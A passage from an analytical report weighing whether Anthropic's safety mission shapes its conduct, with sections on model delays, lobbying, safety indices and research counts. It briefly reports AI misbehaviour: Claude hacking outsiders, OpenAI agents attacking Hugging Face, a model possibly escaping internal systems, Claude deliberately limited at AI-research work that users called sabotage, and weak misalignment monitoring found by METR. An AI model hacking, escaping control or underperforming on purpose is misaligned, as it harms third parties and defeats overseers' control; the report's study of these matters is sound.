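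Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks this is because Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

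A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company will do. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about human extinction does not show that Anthropic will be careful. But disclosing the balancing duty may make caution easier later, since investors who were told about it will find it harder to complain when Anthropic gives up revenue for safety.

### The decisions of 2026

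#### Mythos

By February, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were strong enough at hacking to need better safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few cyber-defence partners. Dario Amodei said that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

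Anthropic's lead is hard to measure, but the company said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. On that one skill, Anthropic was ahead of that one competitor for about eight months and spent four of them without a general release. The delay did no visible harm to its revenue, which more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

Anthropic was holding these models back in the same month that it dropped its written promise to stop when safeguards were not ready, so it acted more strictly than one might expect from its new policy. The initial decision to hold them back also came before the Trust's appointees had a majority on the board, so that majority cannot explain it.

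#### The Pentagon dispute

Also in February, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

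Accepting "any lawful purpose" would have removed most practical limits, because few laws restrict what the government may do with AI. The technology newsletter Platformer argued that the Pentagon could then have used Claude to build the kind of systems Anthropic's founders had set out to prevent. It also noted that three large unions had already sued two federal departments over alleged AI-powered surveillance of social media.

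Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, which was little compared with its 2025 revenue. The wider ban and the designation put far more of its business at risk.

#### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. By the end of November it had brought in METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This costs little in sales but gives outsiders a chance to find embarrassing problems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the commitment as voluntary and unilateral, although a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

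#### Limits on AI research skills

Anthropic also deliberately made Claude Fable 5.2 worse at some kinds of AI research. Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, complained that Claude models sabotaged machine-learning work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company did not degrade answers in real time but had limited some skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Pearl reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026) that Schirano had already set up a tool that sent his research work to competing models.

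This is a direct case of a safety measure driving away a customer. The measure may also benefit Anthropic commercially, because a model that is worse at AI research is less useful to anyone trying to build a competitor to Claude.

#### The November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its newest model by six weeks because its classifiers, the systems that detect misuse, were not yet good enough for such a capable model. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model while it strengthened its monitoring, and said it would try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train later ones. Amodei said the release could slip further if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

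Restricting employees' use is the more unusual step. A firm worried only about misuse by customers would have less reason to slow its own research, especially if its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 10% during the six-week delay, Anthropic gave up roughly $0.8 billion. That is less than 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand before the listing. A delay can also drive customers away permanently, but on these numbers Anthropic could easily afford to wait.

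### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In mid-October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

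Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the thresholds came from existing California law and that the company would revise the section overriding state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this insufficient. He argued that the government must be able to block a dangerous model first and go to court later, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

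Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, then asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's nine complaints:

1. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power. (The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a similar figure.)
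3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up its own AI research.
5. Version 3 of its safety policy dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.
6. It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main policy, with no binding rules on models used internally.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim.
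8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord.
9. Its draft bill would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

Amodei replied on 21 October. He agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He accepted responsibility for the letter to Congress, the "second place" comment and the draft bill, and said Anthropic could have handled them better. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and described the first four items as ordinary business that predated his call for slower development.

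The "ordinary business" defence implies that the founding mission did not restrain Anthropic in these areas, since any large AI developer would have bought the chips and automated its research. Amodei answers that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence everyone else, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". On that view, the mission justifies the spending, so the spending is not evidence of whether a company is pursuing the mission or has abandoned it.

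Amodei also listed nine choices from the past year that he said hurt Anthropic but were good for safety. The right-hand column adds commercial or political reasons that could also explain each choice.

| Amodei's example | What else Anthropic could gain |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | Competitors have to follow the same rules |
| Very strict safeguards against biological weapons | Protection from liability and scandal |
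| Delaying Mythos | The same, for cyberattacks |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Influence over future regulation |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | Loyalty from staff and some customers |
| Supporting export controls | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Less risk that competitors copy its models |
| Publishing long reports on its models | A reputation for openness |
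| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Public goodwill before the listing |

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of these choices. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive and rejects the idea that they were schemes, but he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

Lobbying appears on both lists. Anthropic supported a state safety law one year and proposed overriding parts of state law the next, so its lobbying is poor evidence for either side. The stock gift is large, but it does not affect how Anthropic tests or releases models.

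### What a costly choice can prove

A choice that loses revenue is harder to explain by profit than a safety measure that also makes money, but lost revenue is only one part of the calculation. A firm guided purely by profit would still delay a model if:

R + L + P > C

C is the profit lost through the delay, R is the value of a better reputation, L is the expected saving from avoiding lawsuits and accidents, and P is the value of avoiding political trouble. A delay is therefore evidence of a mission effect only if C is large and R, L and P are small.

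Amodei's theory implies that R is substantial. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when candidates told them this. He says customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. If careful companies attract better staff, a profit-seeking company has a reason to be careful. Critics go further and accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning advertising its products by stressing how dangerous they are. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled that accusation when Anthropic suggested, days after its confidential filing, that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed.

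A reputational motive doesn't rule out a mission effect, though. Anthropic's staff would object to a reckless release partly because the company recruited them with a promise of safety. Without that founding promise, it would have employed different people and lost less by disappointing them. The mission may therefore account for some of R, even if managers respond to R only to keep their staff.

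Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute is the hardest of these decisions to explain by profit. Refusing hurt Anthropic politically, and turning down a customer that wanted only lawful uses avoided little obvious legal liability. Anthropic may have acted to protect its reputation, but it could not have known in February that the benefit to its reputation would outweigh a federal ban.

The Mythos delay is stronger evidence than the November delay that Anthropic's mission affected its safety practice. Anthropic would have faced serious legal and political consequences if criminals had used Mythos for a wave of cyberattacks, but it delayed the model before the incidents of summer 2026 made that danger obvious to everyone. By November those incidents had happened, voters had turned against the industry in the midterm elections, and OpenAI and Google had each restricted a new model, so even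 a company with no safety mission would have had good reason to wait.

Taken together, the delays can also be read less favourably. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to pause there and use its lead for alignment research before continuing. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A company following this plan would accept costly delays and still increase the overall risk by making the race faster. The delays show that Anthropic sometimes accepts financial costs out of caution, but they don't show that Anthropic's existence makes the industry safer.

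### METR's review of the risk report

Spending money on safety does not guarantee good results. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

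METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, a firm with no mission and equally capable models could have made the same claim. The mission therefore did not produce the low risk, which may not last as models improve. Anthropic's willingness to show METR unflattering examples counts in its favour, as does giving METR a place inside the company afterwards. The weak monitoring counts against it, because monitoring is a safety practice that Anthropic could have improved without waiting for rivals or governments.

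### Sixteen days as a listed company

By 5 December 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for 16 days, far too short a time to tell whether the listing affected its safety practice. The November delay may not count as conduct after the listing, because Amodei described the pause as recent and Anthropic could have decided on it before trading began.

The same caution applies to a change in Anthropic's research. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, would shift from trying to explain them fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found a complete explanation difficult but was making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not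 consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team shortened its research horizon two weeks after the listing, which looks like a response to shareholder pressure and resembles OpenAI's move in 2024 from long-term safety research towards current models. But the scientific reasons for the change are plausible, and Anthropic expects that AI may automate much of its research as soon as early 2027, which makes a ten-year project less useful. The team is also still working on safety, whereas OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team.

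The starting date is also uncertain because Anthropic may have changed its behaviour in anticipation of the listing. It filed confidentially on 1 June (Garfinkle, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, 2026) and released its Mythos-class models to the public that month. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but preparing to sell shares also gave the company an extra reason to start selling its best product. An analyst who dates the change to November would count that release as part of Anthropic's record before the listing.

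The new shareholders have few votes, so any pressure from them is more likely to build slowly through the share price, which affects the value of employees' stock and the cost of raising more money. Anthropic may need to raise more, since its compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November, according to Rijo. The first important release decision clearly after the listing will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its new safeguards are good enough to release the delayed model.

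## Measures that follow the same firm over several years

Anthropic's November delay was a single decision, and detecting a trend requires measuring the same firm in the same way repeatedly over several years. Outsiders can do this roughly with counts of published research and with scorecards on which experts grade the companies.

### Safety's share of published research

The longest series comes from Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which estimated the fraction of each firm's published research that concerned safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. That index starts only in 2023, so it has almost nothing from before the merger with Google Brain.

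Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to a yes or no. For each firm, Finke fitted a spline (a curve built from simple pieces joined end to end) to these answers to estimate the chance that a publication at any given date was about safety.

Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline "very robust" and concluded that its reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its output around 2023. At face value, these results don't fit a simple explanation based on legal form, because OpenAI's share rose while it was a capped-profit company preparing to convert, and Anthropic's fell although it was a PBC throughout. Finke thought OpenAI's increase was to be expected from a rational company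 whose models were becoming more powerful, which is the capability explanation.

The samples are small, though. Fifty-nine posts in ten years is about six a year. If three of a year's six posts concern safety, a 90% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from roughly 16% to 84%. With Anthropic's 17 or so posts a year, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 70%. A spline gives narrower intervals because it also uses data from neighbouring years, but Finke noted in a cross-posted version that the three firms' intervals still overlapped or almost did.

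Readers of that version raised several objections. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version would have to include that blog. If Anthropic moved a growing share of its safety work there, the omission could have produced much of the decline.

Anthropic's share could also have fallen without any reduction in safety work, as Finke acknowledged. Suppose a firm publishes ten safety posts and five others one year, and ten safety posts and fifteen others a few years later because its product teams have started writing more. Safety's share would drop from 67% to 40%.

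Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look low compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This matters less when comparing DeepMind with its own past, unless the amount of scientific work also changed.

The same reader objected, more damagingly, that leading developers rarely publish research that would help others improve their best models. Finke replied that successful results ought to appear after about six months, but the reader disagreed. If the reader is right, a firm can raise its measured safety share by keeping more of its other research secret. OpenAI did become more secretive over the period, which may partly explain its rising share.

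Finke thought the study's biggest fault was that it counted every publication equally, whether the work took one person a week or a large team a year.

### Safety papers by topic and by year

Delaney and colleagues read titles and abstracts themselves, and used a language model only as a check. Human feedback was the most common topic among their 80 papers, followed by interpretability (19 papers), robustness, which means making models behave well on unusual inputs (10), and tests for dangerous capabilities (9). Their breakdown by company pools papers from the whole period, so it cannot show whether any firm's output rose or fell.

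Their analysis of incentives is more useful here than the total number of papers. They named three topics that had few or no papers and that they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study. These were building deliberately misaligned models to test safety techniques on, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe from the start. The three firms together had published three papers on these topics in 31 months, about 4% of the total.

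I think a yearly count of such papers would be a better indicator of the mission's effect than a count of all safety research, because a purely commercial firm would have little reason to write them. Only one count exists so far, and it is low. Unpublished work or ordinary mistakes could make it misleading. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version after faulty code left out relevant papers.

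Strauss and colleagues covered more years and used a broader definition of safety. They searched 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, for words such as "risk", "alignment" and "evaluation". They then used a language model to remove papers that only happened to contain those words, which left 1,178 on safety and reliability. Companies wrote 383 of these and universities wrote 795.

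They also credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. By that count, Google DeepMind produced 969 generative AI papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. OpenAI and Anthropic each averaged about a dozen papers a year across all topics, too few to show a reliable trend in safety papers alone. Citation counts are also unreliable, because the dataset lacks the final version of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and the OpenAI papers it does include have 17,709 in total.

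The number of generative AI papers published fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The count is not limited to safety papers, so the fall is not evidence that DeepMind did less safety research. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. Their explanation is consistent with the stricter publication rules that began in early 2023.

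But output also dropped noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no merger and no chatbot to protect, so a shared cause, perhaps a delay in adding recent papers to the database, may account for part of DeepMind's decline. Strauss and colleagues also combined Google and DeepMind for the whole period. This prevents an artificial jump when Google Brain joined DeepMind in 2023, but it hides what DeepMind alone was doing before then.

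### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has had experts grade AI companies four times since late 2024. The experts give letter grades in six areas, and the overall score is their average, with a C worth 2.0 and a B worth 3.0. In the first edition, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The newest edition is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

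| Edition | Evidence up to | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 33 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

The Future of Life Institute changed the indicators in its *AI Safety Index* twice. The December edition (2025) replaced two security tests used in July with a set of safety benchmarks. It also moved lobbying from the governance grade to the information-sharing grade and added three indicators there, including whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The July 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators and added two on current harms, which cover how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use.

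Three areas kept the same 14 indicators in all three editions: risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Reviewers can still weight these indicators as they like. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a reviewer became stricter.

The scores also depend on how much a company discloses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not complete the institute's survey for the July 2025 edition but did for December's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whose reviewers credited both with greater transparency. A firm can therefore raise its score by answering the survey, without changing how it tests or releases models.

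Anthropic's nearly constant score shows how little the averages reveal. Between the last two editions, Anthropic dropped its written commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ to B-, because the framework was still the most detailed and had gained provisions for outside review.

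Individual indicators are more informative. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only company that had run trials with human participants to measure whether its models helped people create biological threats. A year later, the reviewers found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models they assessed. This appears to be a real loss of testing at Anthropic, which had found long laboratory studies too slow to keep up with new models. Anthropic improved on whistleblowing, however. Only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy in July 2025, but Anthropic had published one by July 2026.

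### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. They have published three editions, in 2023, 2024 and December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions for the first time and made several harder. The average score fell by 17 points to 41, partly because of these changes and partly because four newly added companies scored badly.

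OpenAI lost 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while Google and Anthropic each lost fewer than ten. Of the six companies scored in every edition, OpenAI and Meta dropped from the top two places to the bottom two, and Anthropic and AI21 Labs rose from the lower half to the top two. When the questions change, ranks are safer to compare than points because every company faces the same new questions. But a firm can still rise or fall because the new questions suit it better or worse than the old ones did.

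The way the team collected the information also changed. Anthropic submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the Stanford team compiled the 2025 one from public material, with an AI agent helping to find anything the researchers had missed. OpenAI and Google submitted reports in both years.

The completed conversion cannot have caused OpenAI's decline, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) finalised all the scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* before October 2025. Anticipation of the conversion could have caused it, since OpenAI had proposed the change in December 2024. However, Meta lost 29 points with no conversion planned.

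Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* argues that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. A founding mission could therefore affect transparency. But the highest transparency score, 95, went to IBM, which never declared a founding mission about safe AI, and companies that sell to other businesses scored much better than the rest. A commercial strategy can evidently produce transparency without such a mission.

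### A calculation for OpenAI's conversion

Of these series, only the AI Safety Index has a usable reading on each side of OpenAI's conversion on 28 October 2025. The December 2025 edition can serve as "before", because its evidence ended eleven days after the conversion and mostly described earlier conduct. The July 2026 edition is "after". Using the average of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the comparison, the difference-in-differences estimate is:

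(2.28 − 2.31) − [(2.66 − 2.67) + (2.01 − 2.08)] ÷ 2 = −0.03 − (−0.04) = +0.01

This is this report's own arithmetic, and the institute has published no such estimate. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and the comparison firms' by 0.04 on average, so OpenAI did very slightly better than expected. One grade step, such as from C to C+, is worth about 0.3 points, so an effect of 0.01 is indistinguishable from none. (OpenAI's letter grade did drop from C+ to C, but only because its score crossed the boundary at 2.3.)

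Other reasonable choices give different answers. The calculation could start from July 2025, to leave out any changes OpenAI made as the conversion approached. It could also use only the three areas whose indicators never changed. The institute published letter grades for those areas, which have to be turned back into numbers.

| Starting edition | Grades used | Change at OpenAI | Average change at the other two | Estimated effect |
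|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Overall score | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| July 2025 | Overall score | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| December 2025 | Three unchanged areas | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| July 2025 | Three unchanged areas | +0.63 | +0.43 | +0.20 |

(The second estimate is 0.045 before rounding.)

The largest estimate, +0.20, depends on a single grade, the F that OpenAI received for existential safety in July 2025. The calculation counts that F as zero, but an F can stand for any average below 0.7. If the reviewers' average was actually 0.6, OpenAI's improvement was smaller than calculated and the estimated effect disappears.

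Changes in the panel can also shift scores. Two reviewers left and one joined between the last two editions. If one of seven reviewers marked OpenAI one step lower in every area than a predecessor would have, OpenAI's overall score would fall by about 0.04, four times the main estimate.

The three firms' scores had not been moving in parallel either. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's score rose by 0.21, Anthropic's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.32. The increases at Anthropic and Google DeepMind differed from each other more than either differed from OpenAI's, so their average is a poor estimate of how much OpenAI's score would have changed without the conversion.

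The score also includes the change whose effect it is supposed to measure, because one indicator grades a company's legal structure. The December reviewers had already taken OpenAI's new structure into account. They criticised it but considered a PBC better than a purely for-profit company. Removing the governance grade, as the three-area version does, would also remove the whistleblowing indicators, which do measure safety practice.

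The comparison firms also changed during the same months. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and the Trust's appointees became a majority of its board in April. If the rewrite lowered Anthropic's grades, OpenAI would look better by comparison. If it also made other companies more willing to weaken their policies, as the reviewer's complaint about frameworks "across the board" implies, it affected OpenAI's score too.

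Finally, the July 2026 edition uses evidence only up to 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed. Its estimate covers about seven months in which OpenAI's new structure faced no comparable public test. I would not use any of the four estimates as evidence for or against an effect of the conversion.

### Records that would be more informative

Companies hold much better data than the published indices can offer. Four series would cover most of what this kind of comparison needs.

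| Series | What to record | What is public so far | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | Amount and share of computing power spent on safety research each month | OpenAI's promise of 20% in 2023, and reports that the team received far less | Managers could count product improvements as safety |
| Safety staff | Headcount, arrivals and departures each quarter | About 200 people at OpenAI in May 2026; growth of one DeepMind team up to August 2024 | Reorganisations change who counts as safety staff |
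| Days of testing | Dates when testers got access, when staff began using the model and when the public did | About six months for GPT-4 and one week for GPT-4o | Automated tests can do more in a day |
| Releases delayed | Planned date, actual date, reason and who decided | Two undated requests from OpenAI's safety committee; several delays announced in 2026 | A firm could set an unrealistic date and then take credit for missing it |

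Safety compute is the most useful of the four measures for detecting commercial pressure, because every chip used for safety research can't be used at the same time for training or serving products. The measure needs to include both the amount of safety compute and its share of the firm's total. If a firm's safety compute triples while its total grows sixfold, safety research has more resources but half its former share. Growing danger from more capable models could explain the larger amount, and commercial pressure could explain the smaller share. Monthly figures would give 24 readings in two years, enough to start distinguishing a sudden jump from a trend that was already under way.

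Staff numbers are most useful with names or anonymous identifiers attached, because the total could stay the same even if every experienced researcher left and was replaced by a recruit. Exit interviews conducted by an outsider could also show how many people left because of a governance change.

The date of public release is no longer the only one that matters for testing, because a model can damage a company's own systems, or escape from them, before any customer sees it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Measures of testing time should therefore run to the first broad use inside the company as well as to the public launch.

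Release delays come closest to showing a firm choosing safety over sales, but outsiders normally learn of one only if the firm announces it. A firm that quietly postpones a model for safety reasons gets no credit, while one that publicises a delay caused by an engineering problem may get too much. Recording the planned release date and the reasons for the delay before anyone knows how the public will react would reduce both errors.

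The Future of Life Institute's survey could collect these figures with few changes. It already includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams, and all three firms answered it in 2026. Firms that consider the numbers commercially sensitive could give them to an independent auditor, who would publish only the change since the previous year.

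## Events that moved all three firms at once

Even perfect monthly records would not show why a firm changed. OpenAI published its first safety framework a month after its board changed in November 2023, but a request from the British government may explain it better. In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, the government asked six leading developers, including all three of these firms, to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced a plan for a written policy that same month, while the old board was still in place.

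### Pledges and laws, 2023 to 2026

| Event and date of effect | Main requirements | In place before | Appeared around or after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Inside and outside testing before release; protection of model weights; ways to identify AI-generated content; public reports on major new models | Outside testing and a system card for GPT-4 | Google DeepMind's image watermark (August 2023); origin data in OpenAI's images (February 2024) |
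| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025, with a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above set thresholds | A framework at each firm | Revised frameworks at all three firms by April 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | For the most powerful models: risk assessment, testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | Frameworks and system cards | Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation (September 2025) |
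| California's SB 53, 1 January 2026 | A published framework that the company must follow; a report with each new frontier model; incident reports to the state; protection for whistleblowers | Frameworks, most model reports and OpenAI's whistleblowing policy | Anthropic's whistleblowing policy; separate compliance policies at Anthropic and OpenAI |

The White House commitments were voluntary and covered only models more powerful than those already available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (for DeepMind), Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft signed them. All seven companies, including those that had not merged with anyone, promised to develop tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. DeepMind released its watermark, SynthID, soon afterward, and a study of DeepMind alone might attribute it instead to the merger with Google Brain four months earlier.

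Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts only at the deadline in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the pledge, as one would expect if a founding mission makes firms move sooner. However, they also had some of the most capable models, and so the most urgent need for a framework. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the pledge, when it presumably knew the pledge was coming.

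Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four dangers that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation. Seven weeks after the rules took effect, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, along with an explicit step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which the code also requires. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main list of dangers in April 2025, before the code was final. All three firms signed the code and Meta refused, but Amazon and Microsoft signed too, so signing is only weak evidence about the effect of a founding mission.

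SB 53 made some voluntary practices compulsory. For example, large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy between July 2025 and July 2026. The law does not require companies to publish such a policy, but it is still a simpler explanation than the growing power of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which someone studying only Anthropic might credit.

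OpenAI became a public benefit corporation twelve weeks after the EU's rules took effect and nine weeks before SB 53 did. If the company disclosed more about its models in early 2026 than a year earlier, the two laws could account for all of the increase.

### More capable models

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution. Two weeks later, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for such weapons. None of the three firms changed its legal form or owner in those ten weeks, but their models had reached a similar level of ability at about the same time.

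Models' hacking ability led to similar precautions in 2026, but over a longer period. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos-class models by February, OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August, and Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. All three decisions can be explained by each firm becoming more cautious when its own models became dangerous enough. Studied separately, they could each seem to have a different cause in governance, because Anthropic acted shortly before the Trust's appointees gained a majority, OpenAI acted in its first year under state supervision, and Google acted eight weeks after Demis Hassabis stopped running its laboratory.

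Anthropic would have appeared unusually cautious from February to August 2026, partly because it had reached the danger before its rivals. Subtracting their changes from Anthropic's would not have corrected for that.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for inviting outsiders in, stating that more powerful models have "required stronger safeguards and more challenging risk assessments". A firm can therefore do more safety work each year and still fall behind. One way to express this is:

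coverage(t) = safety work done(t) ÷ safety work needed(t)

If a firm does 50% more safety work each year while the amount needed doubles annually, after three years it does about 3.4 times as much as before, but the need has grown eightfold. An analyst who counted tests would see a large improvement, even though coverage, the share of needed work that gets done, had fallen to 42% of its original level.

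Nobody can measure precisely how much safety work is needed, but METR thought Anthropic's risk was low mainly because its models had limited abilities. That gives some reason for concern about whether Anthropic's safety work covers what is needed.

### The statements of 12 September 2026

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their most capable models. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps:

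1. AI companies bring in outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments work with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to that step whatever its rivals did.

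Three rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". His promise about evaluators was much more specific than his promise about speed. ABC News reported that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to address safety.

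Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Berkowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres (*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, as The Business Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his post did not commit the laboratory.

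Anthropic had already proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Since then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned on 9 September, warning that the company was acting irresponsibly. Berkowitz describes a surge of public and congressional outrage that week. All the leading developers faced this pressure, whatever their legal form. OpenAI had slowed Astra a month before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have caused that decision.

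### The White House Accord

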